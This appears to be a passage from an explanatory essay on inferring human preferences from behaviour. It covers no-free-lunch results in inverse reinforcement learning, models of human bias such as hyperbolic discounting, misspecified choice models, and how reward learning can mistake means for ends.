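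They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose that the simplest pair that yields Nora's policy takes 10,000 characters. Running its planner on its reward function gives her policy. A few more lines can turn the policy into any of the contrived pairs, for example by adding "ignore the rewards and do this". If those lines take 100 characters, none of the contrived pairs needs more than 10,100 characters.

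The same reasoning applies to reversing both parts of a sensible pair. Suppose Nora wants her father to have company and is fairly good at getting what she wants. Putting a minus sign on each part gives a Nora who wants him to be alone and is fairly good at getting the opposite of what she wants. She behaves in exactly the same way, and her program is about as long.

Program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to languages that can express these simple operations briefly. In a note introducing Armstrong's essay, Rohin Shah adds that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and may not extend to other ways of favouring simple explanations, though he thinks those would probably fail too.

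Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is much more complex than the contrived ones. It has to specify how far each of Nora's choices falls short of the best one, including how much an irrelevant number affects what she would pay for chocolate. The contrived pairs need no such details, because they treat Nora as always perfectly rational, always perfectly irrational, or indifferent. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and people disagree about the right answers to Allais's lottery choices, so specifying a sensible pair requires judgements that can't be settled from the policy alone.

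This part of the argument is less convincing. Nora's behaviour comes from a very complicated brain, so the shortest program for it would be long too. If her brain works by wanting things and planning how to get them, that program might contain something like the sensible pair. Always choosing the shortest program could then favour the sensible pair over the contrived ones, even if those were only 100 characters longer.

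The argument about reversal is harder to answer. Writing "minimise" instead of "maximise" may take one more character in one programming language and one fewer in another, and it would be absurd to let this decide whether Nora loves her father. The choice still matters, though it might not if we were choosing between two theories of the planets that made all the same predictions. A machine meant to help Nora will act on the reward function alone, and the reversed one would make it keep visitors away from her father.

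### Watching people do many things

One reply is to watch people in many situations. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and favour simple planners. These assumptions make it harder to explain each choice with a different planner. But if Nora is good at what she does, "she maximises her rewards" and "she minimises the reverse of her rewards" still give the same predictions in every task. Both explanations still hold when her cousin moves in and she goes hiking.

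Shah and colleagues try two further assumptions to exclude the second explanation. The first is that people are close to optimal, which is weaker than Boltzmann rationality but still rules out the possibility that Nora always does the worst thing. The second is that we know what people want in some tasks and can learn from those tasks how they plan.

Tennis is a good example of a task with a known reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional players serve to win the game. This let them infer the players' beliefs about their chances from where they chose to serve. Similarly, if we know that Nora plays chess to win and she usually makes good moves, we can rule out that she always does the opposite of what she wants.

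To apply this to her Sundays, we have to assume she plans her visits much as she plans her chess moves. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, a person can be patient at chess and impulsive with money.

Researchers tested both approaches on simulated people moving around a grid, some of whom were short-sighted or overconfident. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one. But they had to use a neural network to imitate the planning, and its inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better networks would reduce this problem, but they would still need the same assumptions.

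A person's planning may also improve with practice. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the reward of someone who acts badly at first and gets better. They prove that some methods are guaranteed to work in certain cases, and that no such guarantee is possible in others. Their models assume that the person eventually does well by their own reward, which excludes anti-rational learners.

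### What we already know about people

In everyday life, nobody seriously thinks that Nora wants her father to be lonely and keeps failing to make him so. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include beliefs about what counts as roughly rational.

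Treating such assumptions as probabilities, as Ramachandran and Amir did with assumptions about rewards, shows how much an observer's conclusions depend on them. Suppose an observer starts out 99 per cent sure that Nora wants her father to have company and chooses well, and gives a 1 per cent chance that she wants him to be alone and chooses badly. Both explanations predict every visit equally well, so after a hundred Sundays the observer is still 99 per cent sure. That confidence may be justified, but it comes from what the observer already knew about people.

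Leike and colleagues rely on such knowledge when they assume that machines can learn what users intend. They reason that most people can work out one another's intentions, and that machines given enough labelled examples have learned other concepts nobody can define precisely, such as what makes a picture look like a cat or a dog.

This seems a good reason to expect machines to become about as good as people at judging what others want, but a weaker reason to trust them where people judge wrongly. If someone labels a dog as a cat, we can check the animal. But if most people wrongly think that Nora visits for the sake of her inheritance, a machine trained on their labels will make the same mistake, and the rest of the data may not correct it.

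### Asking Nora

A machine could also ask Nora directly whether, on a day when she is going hiking anyway, she would rather her father were settled or lonely. Either way, her hike leaves him lonely the following Sunday, so the only difference is how he is that day. Suppose she says she would rather he were settled. This fits the old rewards but not the new ones, under which she would be indifferent. Her choices on Sundays could not have revealed this preference, because she can't choose how her father is on the day. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) studies which ambiguities each kind of data leaves, and gives this as a reason to combine several kinds.

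Jeon and colleagues treat many other things people do as the same kind of evidence. If Nora switches off a robot when she could have let it carry on, the robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than stopping. Shoes lined up neatly by the door suggest that someone cares about tidiness, because somebody must have made the effort to arrange them. An instruction such as "do not go over the water" counts as a choice among the things the person could have said.

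To use this evidence, the machine has to know which options the person knew they had. If Nora didn't know that the robot had an off switch, we can't infer from her leaving it on that she approved of what it did. The machine also has to work out what would happen under each option, which is harder when the option is saying a sentence than when it is pressing a switch.

Jeon and colleagues interpret all of this evidence through the Boltzmann formula, so their interpretation depends on the same assumption about β. A policy covers what Nora says as well as where she goes. Suppose she tells the machine that she wants her father to have company. A reversed Nora, who wants him to be lonely but always acts against her own wants, would say the same thing. So speech can't establish that people generally speak to get what they want, though it is very useful once we assume that they do.

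### A person who teaches and a machine that stays uncertain

So far, the machine has tried to learn from a person who acts without considering it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, instead treats the person and the machine as players on the same side. They share the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is. If the person wants coffee, the robot's goal should be for the person to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

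Since both players benefit when the robot learns, the person has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the two make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, and only the person knows θ.

Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the person ignored the robot, they would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer only that θ is above 0.5, use the average of the remaining values, 0.75, as its estimate, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead made one of each, their own items would be worth only 1, but a robot that understood the hint would make 50 of each, worth 50.

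Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that experts do not always teach best by acting as they would alone. In one of their examples, a robot watches someone head straight for the most rewarding spot on a map and learns little about anywhere else. The robot learns more if the person takes a detour to include a second good spot. An observer who assumes the person would take the same detour when alone will misread it.

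The approach also gives the robot a good reason to ask questions, because the robot is uncertain about the person's reward function. This is an advantage over a machine that settles on one reward function and then pursues it. But the robot is uncertain only about the reward function, not about how the person pursues it. The best solutions also assume that the two could agree beforehand on how to act and what each action would mean. If the person in the example made one of each by mistake, the robot would interpret that as a hint. A robot could be uncertain about the planner as well, but it would then need some initial view of which planners are likely, and that view would again require normative assumptions.

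### Whether several rewards would help

The problem would remain if we assumed that people have several rewards instead of one. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof uses a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever reward function it is given. A planner can do the same with a list of ten reward functions, so any list is compatible with any behaviour. Putting a minus sign in front of every reward on the list also leaves the behaviour unchanged if the planner reverses each sign again before using the rewards.

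Having several rewards adds further unknowns. Suppose Nora can either visit her father or go hiking, and she visits him 73 per cent of the time. If β is 1, her total reward is about 1 higher when she visits. She may gain 4 from his company and lose 3 by missing the hike. Or she may care nothing for his company, gain 2 by avoiding guilt, and lose only 1 by missing the hike. An observer who assumes a single total doesn't have to choose between these accounts, but a machine does if it has to decide whether to find her father a companion or reassure Nora that she needn't feel guilty.

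Giving up rewards altogether wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose Nora's visits come from a mixture of rules, habits and affections, with no numbers attached. To help her, a machine would still have to judge whether she wants to keep a particular habit or would be glad to be rid of it, and she might visit every Sunday in either case.

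## When human mistakes are read as preferences

Suppose we are confident that Nora generally tries to get what she wants. We can then rule out that she always acts against her own wishes, but a machine that learns from her still needs a choice model that describes how she goes wrong. Any simple choice model will be false of her in some respects, which researchers call misspecification. As a result, the machine may infer that she wants something she did by mistake.

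Boltzmann rationality allows only for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that assumes random errors will infer that this person wants to smoke, and it may predict their smoking very well.

### Giving in to a doughnut

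The main example is a woman called Alice, who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route. It passes a doughnut shop, and she goes in when she reaches it. Another shop selling the same doughnuts was closer to where she started. She should have gone there if she had wanted a doughnut all along, or kept walking if she wanted the café.

Evans and colleagues explain her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides a future reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With an ordinary discount factor like Nora's, each extra step of waiting shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so two future rewards stay in the same order as they get closer. With hyperbolic discounting, the order can change. If k is 1 per day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now, but they would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 and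 change their mind on the thirtieth day.

Suppose k is 1 per step, and Alice starts 2 steps from the nearer doughnut shop, 3 steps from the shop on her route, and 5 steps from the café.

| Option | Reward | Worth at the start | Worth outside the shop on her route |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearer doughnut shop | 6 | 2 | 3 at most |
| doughnut shop on her route | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| café | 15 | 2.5 | 5 |

At the start the café is worth the most, so Alice heads for it. Outside the shop, the doughnut is worth more. Evans and colleagues call her a naive planner because she doesn't foresee this. Beth, a sophisticated planner with the same preferences, foresees it and takes a detour. If the detour makes the café 6 steps away, the café is worth about 2.1 to her at the start, still more than the nearer doughnut.

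A learner's conclusions from Alice's walk depend on its choice model. If it assumes she chooses optimally, it has to explain the route by some extra preference, such as one for that shop or for long walks. If it assumes random errors, it can treat part of the route as a slip, but it has no reason to think the slip was going into the shop. If it assumes she is a naive planner with a k of 1 and that a doughnut is worth 6, it can conclude the café is worth between 12 and 18. At less than 12 she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and at more than 18 she would have walked on.

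So some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows exactly how impatient someone is. Skalse and Abate study this kind of ambiguity more generally in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*.

Evans and colleagues also gave their model three trips by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and once reached the café by the long detour. A model that assumed that people's errors are random inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The model that allowed for time inconsistency gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour is hard to explain if they preferred doughnuts.

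The researchers then showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this was close to an even split. In another experiment, 120 people had already seen the walker go to the café twice and knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the area. They rated temptation the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's. Without that background, people more often suggested that the walker didn't know about the nearer shop, or preferred the other one. People therefore seem to recognise temptation partly from what they already know about a person.

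The model treats the café's full reward of 15 as what Alice really wants, and her preference at the shop door as a lapse. Her route doesn't show that this reading is right, though most of us would probably agree with it. Comparing the model with human judges doesn't show it either, since the judges may make the same assumption. Evans and colleagues say the field needs another standard.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models such lapses differently. A fast system suggests an action, and a slower one can modify it with some effort. In this model, Alice may give in because resisting is tiring. A route that avoids the shop would help her under either model, but a good night's sleep would be more likely to help if the problem is effort.

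### Learning the bias from data

Assuming a well-known bias instead of random error makes a learner's inferences worse if the bias is the wrong one. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting might decide that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the unfinished paper so that the student can write it again.

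This is why Shah and colleagues tried to learn how people plan. The twelve kinds of people in their grid simulations included both of Evans's kinds of time-inconsistent planner, and half of the twelve also made random errors. One version of the method first studied 7,000 demonstrations in which it knew the rewards, and used what it had learned about the person's planning to infer the rewards in another 1,000. The researchers scored each method by the share of the available reward that a machine would collect if it acted on what it had inferred:

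| Simulated person | Assuming perfect choice | Assuming Boltzmann rationality | Learning how the person plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfectly rational | 87% | 74% | 87% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| naive planner who also makes random errors | 53% | 77% | 99% |
| average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% |

Learning how people plan worked best on average, and very well for people like Alice who also made random errors. But all three methods relied on an inexact neural network, and an exact calculation raised the score for the perfectly rational person from 87 to 98 per cent.

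A version of the method that didn't assume people are close to rational predicted 72 per cent of the perfectly rational person's moves in new grids with the same rewards but different walls, while the version that did predicted about 63 per cent. But acting on the rewards inferred without the assumption earned less than 3 per cent of the available reward, compared with more than 85 per cent for those inferred with it. If we choose a learner by how well it predicts people, we could therefore choose the one that is worst at inferring what they value.

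### When mistakes are informative

A perfectly rational person can be harder to learn from than one who makes mistakes. If Nora always chose the drink she likes better, we would learn that she prefers tea to coffee, but not by how much. If she makes more errors when her preference is weaker, we can learn how strong it is from how often she picks coffee.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved that in some cases an observer can learn nothing about the reward from perfectly rational behaviour but can identify it completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour. They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism and short-sightedness, in 20 small random environments. For seven of the eight, an observer learned more from at least some degree of the irrationality than from perfect rationality, provided the observer had enough data and knew exactly how the person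 was irrational.

In a driving simulation, short-sighted planning made drivers' preferences easier to infer. A driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only 3 or 5 steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. After watching the 7-step driver, an observer considering four possible reward functions gave the right one a probability of about 25 per cent, no better than a guess. After watching the 3-step driver, the observer gave it about 50 per cent.

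The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong choice model. When Chan and colleagues assumed Boltzmann rationality for people with other biases, the conclusions could be worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour. Suppose someone takes a small reward nearby because they plan too few steps ahead to see a larger one. An observer who assumes the person saw both will infer that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. More observations of the same kind would make the observer more confident in this mistake.

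An approximate model may be enough to avoid this. In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. An observer who assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness also did better than one who ignored short-sightedness altogether. But each simulated person had only one bias, while real people have a mixture. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so inferences about it are hard to check.

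### What people do not notice

People also make choices that look odd because they plan with a simplified picture of the world. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, imagine a woman who would much rather get her coffee from a bakery than from a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

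Rane and colleagues tested this with mazes in which some obstacles had gaps. One simulated walker ignored the gaps and reached their favourite goal in only one of three mazes, because in the other two it was accessible only through a gap. A learner that inferred only the rewards confidently picked the wrong goal as the favourite. Another learner also inferred whether the walker had noticed the gaps, and it picked the right goal. It could do so because the walker chose that goal in the one maze where they could reach it without using a gap, which suggested that they had avoided it elsewhere for some reason other than preference.

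The researchers also showed the routes to 100 people. In this difficult case, 70 per cent identified the favourite goal, and at least 98 per cent did so in each of three easier cases. Their judgements correlated at 0.970 with those of the learner that inferred both things, and at 0.757 with those of the learner that inferred only rewards. These correlations rest on four cases, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook the gaps, and would always choose their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this information, but not that they would think of it themselves.

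Ignoring a person's simplified picture of the world can do the most harm when that person plans far ahead. Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on the learner's resulting loss: the difference between that picture and reality, multiplied by the largest reward and by γ/(1 − γ)². Here γ is the discount factor, which is closer to 1 when the person gives more weight to future rewards. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases γ/(1 − γ)² from 90 to 9,900.

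Inferring what a person believes about the world is much harder outside a maze. In the maze, the researchers knew in advance that the gaps were the only thing a walker might miss. They point out that someone who wants financial support may not apply for it because they don't know they are eligible. A machine would have to consider a huge number of possibilities like this.

### Whether small errors stay small

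Since nobody will ever have a perfect choice model of Nora, it matters a great deal whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that under certain conditions it does:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the choice model

The error in the choice model is the difference between how the person behaves and how the model predicts someone with their reward function would behave, averaged over the situations they encounter. If we halve this error, the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward also halves.

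One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, called strong log-concavity, is roughly that predicted behaviour keeps responding to reward in the same direction. If Nora already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate must not make her switch to vanilla. The constant c measures the strength of this response, and the guarantee is weak when c is small. Under the Boltzmann formula with a β of 1, if Nora chooses tea 99.9 per cent of the time, the implied reward gap is 6.9, while if she chooses it 99.99 per cent of the time, the gap is 9.2. An error of less than a tenth of a percentage point in predicting her choices can therefore change the inferred gap by a third.

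Hong and colleagues also proved that when actions can vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, there is always a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward would be inferred very inaccurately. This person differs from the model at precisely the actions that appear in the data, so the researchers doubt that such people exist.

In their experiments, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made their choice model more like the real players, the learner's estimate of the pad's position improved. But the learner only had to find that position, whereas Nora's reward function has four numbers even in a very simple model of her Sundays.

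Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong assumptions about people a learner can tolerate when it has unlimited data. If the inferred reward only has to lead to the same best policies as the true one, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality only needs the person to choose the best action in each situation more often than any other. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because outside the doughnut shop she usually goes in. If the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, this learner can be wrong only about β. A learner that assumes people choose perfectly can't tolerate any error.

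They also found that none of the usual choice models could guarantee the right answer if the learner assumed the wrong discount factor or was wrong about the effects of actions. They expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024) then proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the ranking far from correct.

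Nora's Sundays show how this can happen. Suppose her discount factor is 0.91 but the learner assumes 0.9. The learner can add γh(next state) − h(this state) to her rewards without changing its predictions. Let h be 1,000 when her father is settled and 0 when he is lonely:

| Father this Sunday | Nora's action | True reward | Another reward that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| settled | visit | 1 | −99 |
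| settled | hike | 4 | −996 |
| lonely | visit | −4 | 896 |
| lonely | hike | −1 | −1 |

If her father is settled today and γ is 0.9, always visiting is worth 15 more than always hiking under both reward functions. With Nora's real γ of 0.91, the terms containing h no longer cancel exactly. Always visiting is then worth about 17 more than always hiking under the true rewards, but about 94 less under the other ones. A smaller mistake about γ would have the same effect if h were larger.

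Nobody would believe that a dull visit to a lonely father is worth 896 to Nora. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that we might avoid some of these failures by excluding such reward functions in advance, provided we don't exclude the true one. Their theorem shows that learners aren't guaranteed to avoid these failures without further restrictions, but it doesn't show that they usually fail this badly.

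Another of their theorems shows that in any choice model where behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including Boltzmann rationality, two reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour while ranking policies in nearly opposite ways. For example, if β is 1 and Nora chooses tea 50.1 per cent of the time, tea is worth 0.004 more to her than coffee, but if she chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time, it is worth 0.004 less.

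Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error, because they measure the difference between the numbers. Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible error, because their measure compares how the numbers rank policies and ignores how large the numbers are. If Nora hardly cares what she drinks, the error is harmless. But if she is exhausted and has to choose between two medical treatments, she might choose almost at random even though the difference matters enormously to her. A machine that got her preference backwards could then do serious harm.

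The two sets of results therefore do not conflict:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions that fit the behaviour | one | usually many |
| What counts as a small error | the numbers are close | the rankings of policies are close |
| What they ask for | a small error on average | a small error whatever the true reward is |
| Other main condition | strong log-concavity | none for a wrong discount factor, beyond an environment in which actions matter |

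Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount factor causes only a limited error in predicted behaviour. The reward of 896 doesn't contradict this, because their proof relies on the assumptions that rewards have a maximum size and that only one reward function fits. Their limit can be too loose to be useful. In Nora's case, with two actions, rewards no larger than 4, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, it allows an error of about 18. On the same scale, mistaking a 99 per cent chance for a 1 per cent chance is an error of 4.5.

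Skalse and Abate object that more than one reward function fits in most real cases, and that nobody has shown when to expect strong log-concavity. Hong and colleagues accept that their first condition is strong, and warn that relying on their guarantee when log-concavity fails could cause catastrophic, unnoticed errors. The result from Hong and colleagues is a good reason to improve choice models for narrow tasks, where only a few numbers are unknown. To learn what Nora values more generally, we would need to combine a better choice model with other evidence that narrows down the rewards, such as her answers to questions.

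### People who are still finding out what they like

In 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to drop the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. They considered a film service whose user is still trying out genres, and compared two models of how such a person improves.

In one model, the observer knows only that the user's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. The observer can still do well by always assuming that the user's latest choice is the best one. Over time, the loss from doing this is hardly greater than the loss from the user's own mistakes. But no method is guaranteed to find out how much better one genre is than another. If a user ends up watching only thrillers, the observer may be unable to tell whether they find comedies slightly worse or unbearable.

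In the other model, the user's estimates of what they like become accurate, but their choices stay noisy, as the Boltzmann formula describes. If the observer knows β, they can work out the gaps in reward from how often the user has chosen each genre, as with Nora's tea and coffee. The early experiments matter less as choices accumulate. Here too, the observer can learn more from a user who keeps making mistakes than from one who stops.

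Both models assume that people eventually learn, so neither would describe Alice if she kept giving in to doughnuts every week for years.

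## When means are read as ends

A learner can infer the wrong values from someone's choices even when that person makes no mistakes. Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine every autumn. A learner that treats each choice as evidence of immediate reward will infer that she enjoys being vaccinated, when she gets the vaccine only to avoid flu.

Miriam's case comes from de Font-Reaulx, who proposes that an outcome's value to a person is how good it is in itself, plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. For the vaccine, this comes to:

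value of vaccine = reward of the vaccination itself + cut in the risk of flu × how bad flu is

Suppose Miriam's reward is −50 for catching flu and −1 for a sore arm, and the vaccine cuts her risk of flu from 10 to 4 per cent. Getting vaccinated then raises her expected reward by −1 + 0.06 × 50 = 2.

A utility function can record that Miriam values the vaccine at 2 and avoiding flu at 50. It then looks as if she wants two separate things, one much more than the other. We can't predict from these numbers alone what she would do if a blood test showed that she was already immune. We can if we also know that she values the vaccine only as a way to avoid flu, because the vaccine would then be worth −1 to her and she would stay at home. We could also predict that she would want a nasal spray she has never heard of, if it cut her risk to 1 per cent.

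De Font-Reaulx thinks that we use such links to predict one another's preferences about things that have never come up. For example, de Font-Reaulx doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, since scorpions threaten things the cousin presumably values, such as health. This is a good reason for a machine to learn links as well as preferences. But Miriam's trip to the clinic doesn't reveal the link. She might be going because her employer gives vaccinated staff a day off, in which case she would go even if she were immune.

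A machine that mistakes a means for an end may help in the wrong way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If this person prefers the taste of vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often. If the person chooses them only to stay healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream. Getting this wrong does little harm, but Marklund and colleagues show that the same kind of mistake can lead a machine to adopt the worst possible policy.

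### One step from the goal

A means can have a low reward and a high state value, as when Nora's visit to her lonely father brings a reward of −4 but leads to a state worth 10. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward function conflates reward with state value if it is a mixture of the two:

learned reward = (1 − w) × true reward + w × state value

Here w, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1. Adding a constant to the learned reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, makes no difference.

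The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward, M. At each step, the machine can try to move on or stay where it is. Moving on from the common state works only with a small probability, ε. Moving on from the means always leads to the end. The machine can't stay at the end, which always leads back to the common state.

Let M be 100 and ε be 1 per cent. A machine that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. It earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, the best possible average. Staying in the common state earns 0 per step, and staying at the means earns −1, the worst possible average.

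This process never stops and has no discounting, so the total reward from any state would be infinite. Marklund and colleagues therefore subtract the best average reward per step, 0.97, from each step's reward before adding the rewards up. If we set the value of the common state to 0, the end is worth 100 − 0.97 = 99.03. The means is worth −1 − 0.97 + 99.03 = 97.06, almost as much as the end.

| State | True reward | State value | Learned reward with 5% conflation |
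|---|---|---|---|
| common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| means | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| end | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

A machine that maximises the learned reward can get 3.90 per step by staying at the means. If it keeps moving, it gets 3.90 + 99.95 every 102 steps, or about 1.02 per step. So it stays at the means forever, where its true reward is −1 per step.

The learned reward for the end is still about 25 times as high as the reward for the means, but the machine can collect it only about once every 102 steps, while it can collect the reward for the means at every step. Even if the learner gets everything else right, a mistaken reward of 1 for the means is enough to keep the machine at the means, because staying brings 102 every 102 steps and moving on would bring only 101.

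In this example, the machine gets stuck once conflation exceeds about 2 per cent. This threshold is roughly ε + 1/M, so it falls as the end becomes rarer and more valuable. If M were 10,000 and ε were 0.1 per cent, conflation of about 0.11 per cent would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any conflation, however small, will lead the machine to choose the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

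Marklund and colleagues designed the example to be fragile, and the proof covers only this example. The example depends on the machine being unable to revisit the high-reward state often, but able to stay easily in a state with a high state value and a low reward. Some real goals plausibly have both features. They imagine an AI therapist that helps people with obsessive-compulsive disorder resist a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. If it gets a reward for each short success, and nothing more once a patient has recovered and left, it may never help patients get beyond the first minute. They accept that the provider would notice this and fix it, but other means might then cause the same problem.

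### How comparisons produce the mistake

Standard preference learning assumes that people who compare two short clips of behaviour judge each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards in it. The learner puts these sums into the Boltzmann formula, which for two options is also called the Bradley–Terry model.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that people also consider what is likely to happen next. In their model, people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the value they assign to the clip's final state. Someone who cares only about winning at chess can then prefer one unfinished game to another because of the position on the board.

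Suppose people compare clips in this way, but the learner assumes they use partial return. In one clip, the machine starts in the common state and stays there, and in the other, it starts there and reaches the means. The shared starting state cancels out, so people favour the second clip by 97.06, the difference in state value between the two final states. If the learner gives each state a reward, it can fit this preference only by making the reward for the means 97.06 higher than that for the common state.

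Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove that this happens in general when each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, the comparisons connect all the states, and there is unlimited data. The learned reward then equals the state value plus a constant, so the conflation is complete. With an ε of 1 per cent, this leads to the worst policy whenever M is greater than about 1.01. Longer clips contain more of the actual rewards, so the learner would recover some mixture of reward and state value. The proof doesn't cover such clips, but in this example even a small share of state value could be enough to produce the worst policy.

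### What people compare

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, also argue that partial return is a poor model of people's comparisons. They imagine one clip that shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, and another in which a car escapes a crash but scrapes the wall. The first has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second.

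Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones. If nothing happens by chance, this is:

regret = state value at the start − (reward in the clip + state value at the end)

Suppose a robot is 5 steps from its goal and each step costs 1. If it takes two steps towards the goal, its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes two steps away, its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2. When chance is involved, regret depends on the decision, not on luck, so buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

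To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who seemed not to understand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

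The regret model predicted these preferences better. On average, it gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for partial return and 50 per cent for guessing (geometric means, calculated from the reported prediction errors). Neither model predicted individual choices well, but among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. This is direct evidence that people consider more than the rewards in a clip.

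The van's moves involved no chance, so the experiment can't show whether people were judging its decisions or its prospects. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, give another reason to doubt that people generally judge by regret, which is that people can't estimate regret if they don't know the best policy. The paper assumes that people only forecast roughly how well the machine they are watching will do from then on. That assumption is more plausible when the machine does something its judges couldn't do themselves.

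Marklund and Van Roy object that the regret model relies on people having true beliefs. Suppose someone wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly, and wrongly believes the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. They will prefer a clip in which it heads for the left edge. A learner that interprets their preference as a sign of low regret, and knows the left edge is a dead end, will infer that they want the robot at the left edge.

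### Whether rewarding means only speeds up learning

Rewarding means can still be useful. A machine that gets a reward only at the end may take a very long time to find it, and rewards along the way can guide it there. A safe way to provide them is to add γh(next state) − h(this state) to the rewards, because this leaves the best policy the same, as it did for Nora. If h is the state value, the machine gets credit for reaching a better state and loses that credit if it goes back.

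Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that standard preference learning can produce rewards of this kind by accident. If people judge by regret but the learner assumes partial return, the learned reward for each action approximates its advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. In the three-state example, the advantages are:

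| State | Moving on | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| common | 0 | −0.97 |
| means | 0 | −1.97 |

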